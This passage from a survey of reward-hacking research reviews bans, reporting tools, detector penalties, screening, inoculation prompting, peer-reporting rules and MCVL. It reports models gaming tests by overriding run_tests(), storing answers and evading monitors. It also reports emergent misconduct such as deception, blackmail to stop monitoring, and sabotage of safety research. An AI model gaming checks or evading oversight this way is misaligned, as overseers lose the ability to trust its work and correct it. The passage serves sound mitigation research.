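Models from 2026 seem to respond better. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Some checkers rejected valid answers and others used incorrect test data. Each model made 45 attempts under each of these conditions:

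| Condition | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 23.6% |
| One-sentence ban | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

The written policy forbade storing answers and editing the test files. The reporting tool let an agent tell an independent authority that something was wrong with the task. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely, and the share of problems solved didn't fall. The two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gamed more often than usual when it had only the policy or only the tool.

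On its own, the policy cut the number of attempts with stored answers from 50 to 12, but the number that edited the tests fell only from 35 to 23.

The tool probably helps because it gives the agent an honest option when it can't pass a task honestly. Alice and Bob had no such option in the peer verification game. But Vaid's agents could also report a faulty test, and most cheated anyway once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Gomez's agents had no such examples, so the tool might help less in a team where gaming is already rewarded.

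These results don't prove that newer models are more obedient. METR chose a task that o3 hacked in most runs, while the models in Gomez's experiment gamed less than a quarter of the time without any instruction. Gomez also left out six models that gamed too rarely to be worth testing, and nine problems are a small sample.

### Punishing gaming during training

A ban leaves the reward for gaming in place, so the next step is to change the reward. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways to do this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model earned reward for solving medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each prompt mentioned that a function, run_tests(), would check the solution. The model could replace this function by writing its own run_tests(), which could approve anything, but the prompt didn't mention this.

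Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. After about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. In tests after training, 79% of the model's answers were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. The researchers varied the function's name in these tests, so the model hadn't just memorised "run_tests".

They then tried two ways of handling attempts that a detector flagged. A penalty subtracted as much reward as a correct solution earned. Screening dropped the attempt from training, so it had no direct influence on the model. They ran each version three times, for 200 steps.

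With a perfect detector, hacking after training was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both models also solved more problems honestly than a model trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers. Screening may have left some hacking because it dropped only the attempts that failed the real tests. The model could still earn reward for a correct solution that also replaced the test function, and this behavior kept becoming more common.

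The results were more mixed with imperfect detectors. When the researchers made the perfect detector wrong at random 10% of the time, one of the three runs with penalties ended in hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. No run ended in hacking when the penalty came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, even though the probe was right only 80% of the time during training. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85–95% of the hacks, and penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection.

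Screening was less reliable. One of three runs screened by the probe ended in hacking, as did two of three screened by the judge. In one run, the probe came to reject more than half of all attempts, so each hack it missed had more influence on training.

Less accurate detectors also hurt honest performance more. A penalty applies to a whole program, so a false alarm can teach the model to avoid good code. At the same accuracy, screening did slightly less damage than penalties because a false alarm wastes a good attempt without punishing it.

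### Why the longer test went worse

Three runs per version are too few for much confidence, and Wong and colleagues got less encouraging results from a longer study of the same loophole. They ran each setup ten times for 400 steps. With penalties based on an ordinary probe or judge, most runs still ended in hacking.

Differences in how the probes were trained may explain part of the gap. The earlier probe was trained on labelled hacks on the same kind of problem, while the ordinary probe in the new study was trained on other material. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unprotected runs, it again suppressed hacking well. A company can therefore protect itself fairly well against hacks it has already seen, but has more trouble with new ones.

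Models also learned to evade the monitors, a risk METR had warned about in 2025. METR suggests using a detector to find and fix loopholes in the scoring, rather than to punish the model.

The penalty also has to be the right size. Penalties worth half the reward for a correct solution didn't reduce hacking, which makes sense if gaming still earned more than honest work, as in the detection threshold for reinforcement learning. When the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion, up to twice the reward, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

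Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve monitoring on two other tasks. In one, a model answered medical questions from patients who suggested their own diagnosis, and earned half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger model as judge. When the monitor was a probe, they also switched from penalties to screening.

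On the medical task, gaming fell by 22 to 23 percentage points with either monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On the biographies, it fell by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe caught only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared as gaming became established, so using its output better couldn't achieve much.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that proportionally shrinking the advantage of suspicious attempts worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because it mainly affects the hacks that earn a lot. The method reduced hacking substantially in Qwen3-4B and a larger version of the model, and their coding performance recovered.

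All these penalties change the model's weights. The fines in the peer verification game, which mostly failed to end mutual approval, only added information to the agents' memories.

### Permitting gaming

Instead of punishing the model, the company can tell it during training that gaming is allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. For instance, the company could add a line to each job saying that the function only has to pass the five example tests. This lowers the company's stated standard to match what its grader rewards. A model that stores the answers is then following instructions, so the reward doesn't teach it to ignore them. The company removes the line before it puts the model to work.

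Anthropic used this method against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Many researchers worry about this more than about gaming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported that gaming can cause it. They trained models in coding environments that had exploitable loopholes and that the company used for its real products. According to Rogero, models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

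*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the study as finding that three measures worked: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe inoculation as the most reliable way to prevent the wider misconduct. The inoculated models still hacked, but the hacking didn't spread into other bad behavior.

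Jose and Stastny got the same result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways around them. The models that learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. One measure tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and another tested whether it would frame a colleague. Models that hacked without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Models that had permission to hack scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

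Permission seems to work only if the model gets it while it is learning to hack. Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke approvingly of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But when it then learned to hack without the permission in its prompt, its misconduct score rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's stated opinion of reward hacking is therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect its behavior.

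In a third study, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation also had a large effect, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI had less success when they repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models. The average rate of misconduct was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack. However, the rates were low on all but one of their tests and the uncertainty was large, so they draw only limited conclusions from this result.

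### Does the gaming itself go away?

Anthropic's result concerns what else a model does once it has learned to game. A company that sells code also needs the gaming to stop when it removes the permission. The original inoculation papers offered some hope that it would, but they tested fine-tuning on worked examples, where the model copies someone else's answers instead of learning from rewards for its own.

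Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all gamed the tests, and the model learned to game. When they inoculated the model by adding a line to each training prompt asking for code that passed only the given test, it gamed less after training and solved more problems. Two of the four wordings of this line left the model better at honest programming than it was before training, possibly because it had still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

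Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and co-authors, gives a simpler example. They trained a model on Spanish answers in all capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When they later left out the instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals. The instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

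The wording matters a great deal. Wichers and colleagues also tried to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers to mathematics problems. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. They suggest testing several wordings on the model before training and choosing the one that produces the most misconduct. In most of their experiments, wordings that encouraged the behavior more strongly tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

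Reinforcement learning has produced less consistent results. In the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used, the training prompt explained exactly how to tamper with the checking function. Two models hacked when the prompt included that explanation and almost never when it didn't. In *Steering RL Training*, though, inoculation gave only modest protection against hacking. Some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost total hacking. The wording that gave the best protection, which also described the loophole, reduced honest performance the most.

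Mallen points out that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning needed instructions that closely matched the misconduct. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts after reading the permission, so the gaming it learns from is more likely to be a response to that permission. In fine-tuning, the gamed answers already exist, and a vague instruction may not explain them.

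Stopping an unwanted behavior doesn't always produce the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely both corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer. Inoculation could similarly stop the coding model from storing answers but fail to make it write working code.

### Has the habit gone, or is it waiting for a cue?

Inoculation uses a different prompt in training than in use, and that difference alone can hide a learned habit. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested this by training models with irrelevant lines in the prompt, such as a fact about Venus. In several of the seven setups, removing these lines after training also weakened the learned behavior. The models had apparently learned to behave that way only when they saw the familiar line.

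The researchers also reworded the inoculation prompt in many ways, so that the model had no single phrase to rely on. This helped it keep the good habits it had learned, but usually brought back some of the bad ones. In the setup that taught reward hacking, rewording removed most of the protection against wider misconduct. These experiments mostly used weaker models and a single run for each result. The researchers also can't say how much of inoculation's effect comes from the change of prompt.

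Inoculation prompts, which ask for the misconduct during training, probably do more than teach a model to misbehave only when the prompt is present. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, they protected better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing.

A hidden habit could still return by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled the one used in training, sometimes even if it had the opposite meaning. If the company's training prompt says that a function only has to pass the example tests, a customer who writes that it must do more than pass them might trigger the behavior they want to avoid. Training models on their own answers or on examples that included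 reasoning reduced the misconduct but didn't eliminate it. Both are closer to how Anthropic probably uses the method.

Tan and co-authors had found a similar weakness. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), an instruction as simple as "You are evil" easily brought out misconduct in models that had seemed safe.

Diluting bad training data can leave a model with misalignment that appears mainly when a prompt resembles that data. This matters for a company whose filter misses some gaming. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 80% ordinary conversations and 20% code with hidden security flaws. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a code format like the one in the training data.

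*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to avoid accidental cues by replacing the written permission with a trained label that users can't type. Two of three models stored test answers far less often with this method than with written permission. But describing the trick in ordinary words still brought it back in two of the three, so the label prevents only one of the ways to trigger it.

### Letting agents report each other

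Agents from different companies can't all have the same training, so whoever runs a shared platform needs another way to enforce its rules. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report each other, and the platform could remove an agent that broke the rules. They simulated marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors, some fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code and others instructed to win at all costs.

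The simplest rule removed any agent that somebody reported. The fine-tuned bad actors filed many false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to, and in two of the three simulations the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The students who marked down their rivals' envelopes had a similar incentive. In the fishing simulation, the fine-tuned bad actors' reports were mostly accurate, probably because other agents' overfishing also reduced their own catch.

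A better rule has a small model check each report before the platform acts on it. Ye and Steinhardt called one version Backfire, because it removes the reporter if the check fails. This deters false reports but also punishes honest mistakes. Their most reliable rule, EscRepVote, gives each agent a reputation instead:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the check has confirmed, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3, and its report is enough to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report lowers the reputation to 1/3, so the platform won't check the agent's next accusation unless somebody else makes it too. The agent needs six accurate reports to recover from the first false one, another twelve for the second, and another eighteen for the third. An agent that keeps mixing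 true and false reports will therefore lose its influence.

The table shows how well each rule singled out the fine-tuned bad actors for removal. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters (Backfire) | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
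| Reputation with escalating penalties (EscRepVote) | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and bad actor, with scores from 1.77 to 4.47. Backfire reached 6.83 against chatbots explicitly told to abuse the reports, but its worst score was below 1. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

All of this depends on someone recognising violations. The small model that checked reports was imperfect, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that try to fool it. They scored the rules with a larger model, GPT-5 mini, which agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents and tended to miss violations. On a real platform, agents might also hide their misconduct from each other.

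The scores measure whether the right agents were removed, not whether the remaining agents behaved better. In the meme market, removing harmful posts didn't make agents more careful. Removing bad actors can still raise the average standard through selection.

### Judging a lesson before learning it

Most of these measures need a detector. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method, MCVL, that instead relies on what an agent valued before it found the loophole. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do by the agent's current values, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it would score lower.

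In one simple game, an agent first learns to push a box upwards. It then plays a version with a button that gives 5 extra points, but collecting them repeatedly moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to keep pressing the button. An MCVL agent predicts that learning from the button would make it push the box down, which it currently values less, so it ignores the reward. In another version, where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with pushing the box up, it accepts the reward.

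Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four such games and three simulated robot tasks. The ordinary agents learned to game the reward in all of them. The MCVL agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though MCVL has no access to that reward.

The method also limits how much performance the agent can lose by accepting one experience, provided its estimate of each copy's true performance is off by at most ε. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, its true performance can be at most 2ε worse, because its estimate might be ε too high and the other copy's ε too low. With an error of up to 5 points, accepting one experience could lower true performance by up to 10 points. This guarantee covers only one experience at a time, so a long series of small losses could still add up to serious drift.

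MCVL needs examples without gaming to establish the agent's initial values. An agent that starts with bad values would protect those instead. This could be a problem for language models, which can pick up gaming from a small share of their earlier training examples, as Khalifa and colleagues' models did. The agent also has to predict the results of its actions correctly. In a game about watering tomatoes, a bucket made every plant look watered, and MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a world model that the bucket didn't affect.

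Training two copies for each suspicious experience takes a lot of compute, even though the agent skips the check when a reward is close to the predicted value. The experiments used small agents that learn to estimate the value of each action, and nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model trained with GRPO.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it changes | Best evidence | Known failure |
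|---|---|---|---|
| One-line ban | The instructions | Gaming fell from 23.6% to 16.9% in eight recent models (Gomez) | Almost no effect on o3 (METR) |
| Written policy and reporting tool | The instructions and the honest options | Gaming fell from 23.6% to 5.3% (Gomez) | Two Gemini models still gamed |
| Penalty for detected gaming | The reward | Hacking of about 0% with a perfect detector, against 79% without one (*Steering RL Training*) | Most runs still hacked with ordinary monitors (Wong and colleagues) |
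| Screening out detected gaming | The attempts the model learns from | Hacking of 0.9% with a perfect detector (*Steering RL Training*) | Two of three runs hacked with a weak judge |
| Inoculation prompting | What the model learns about breaking rules | Hackers scored like models that never hacked on wider misconduct (Jose and Stastny) | Gaming can remain, and similar prompts can trigger misconduct (Dubiński and colleagues) |
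| Peer reports with reputations | Which agents stay | First or second of five rules in 11 of 12 settings (Ye and Steinhardt) | Depends on a model that can recognise violations |
| MCVL | Which experiences the agent learns from | Close to training on the true reward in seven small tasks (Opryshko and colleagues) | Needs a start free of gaming, and has no test on language models |
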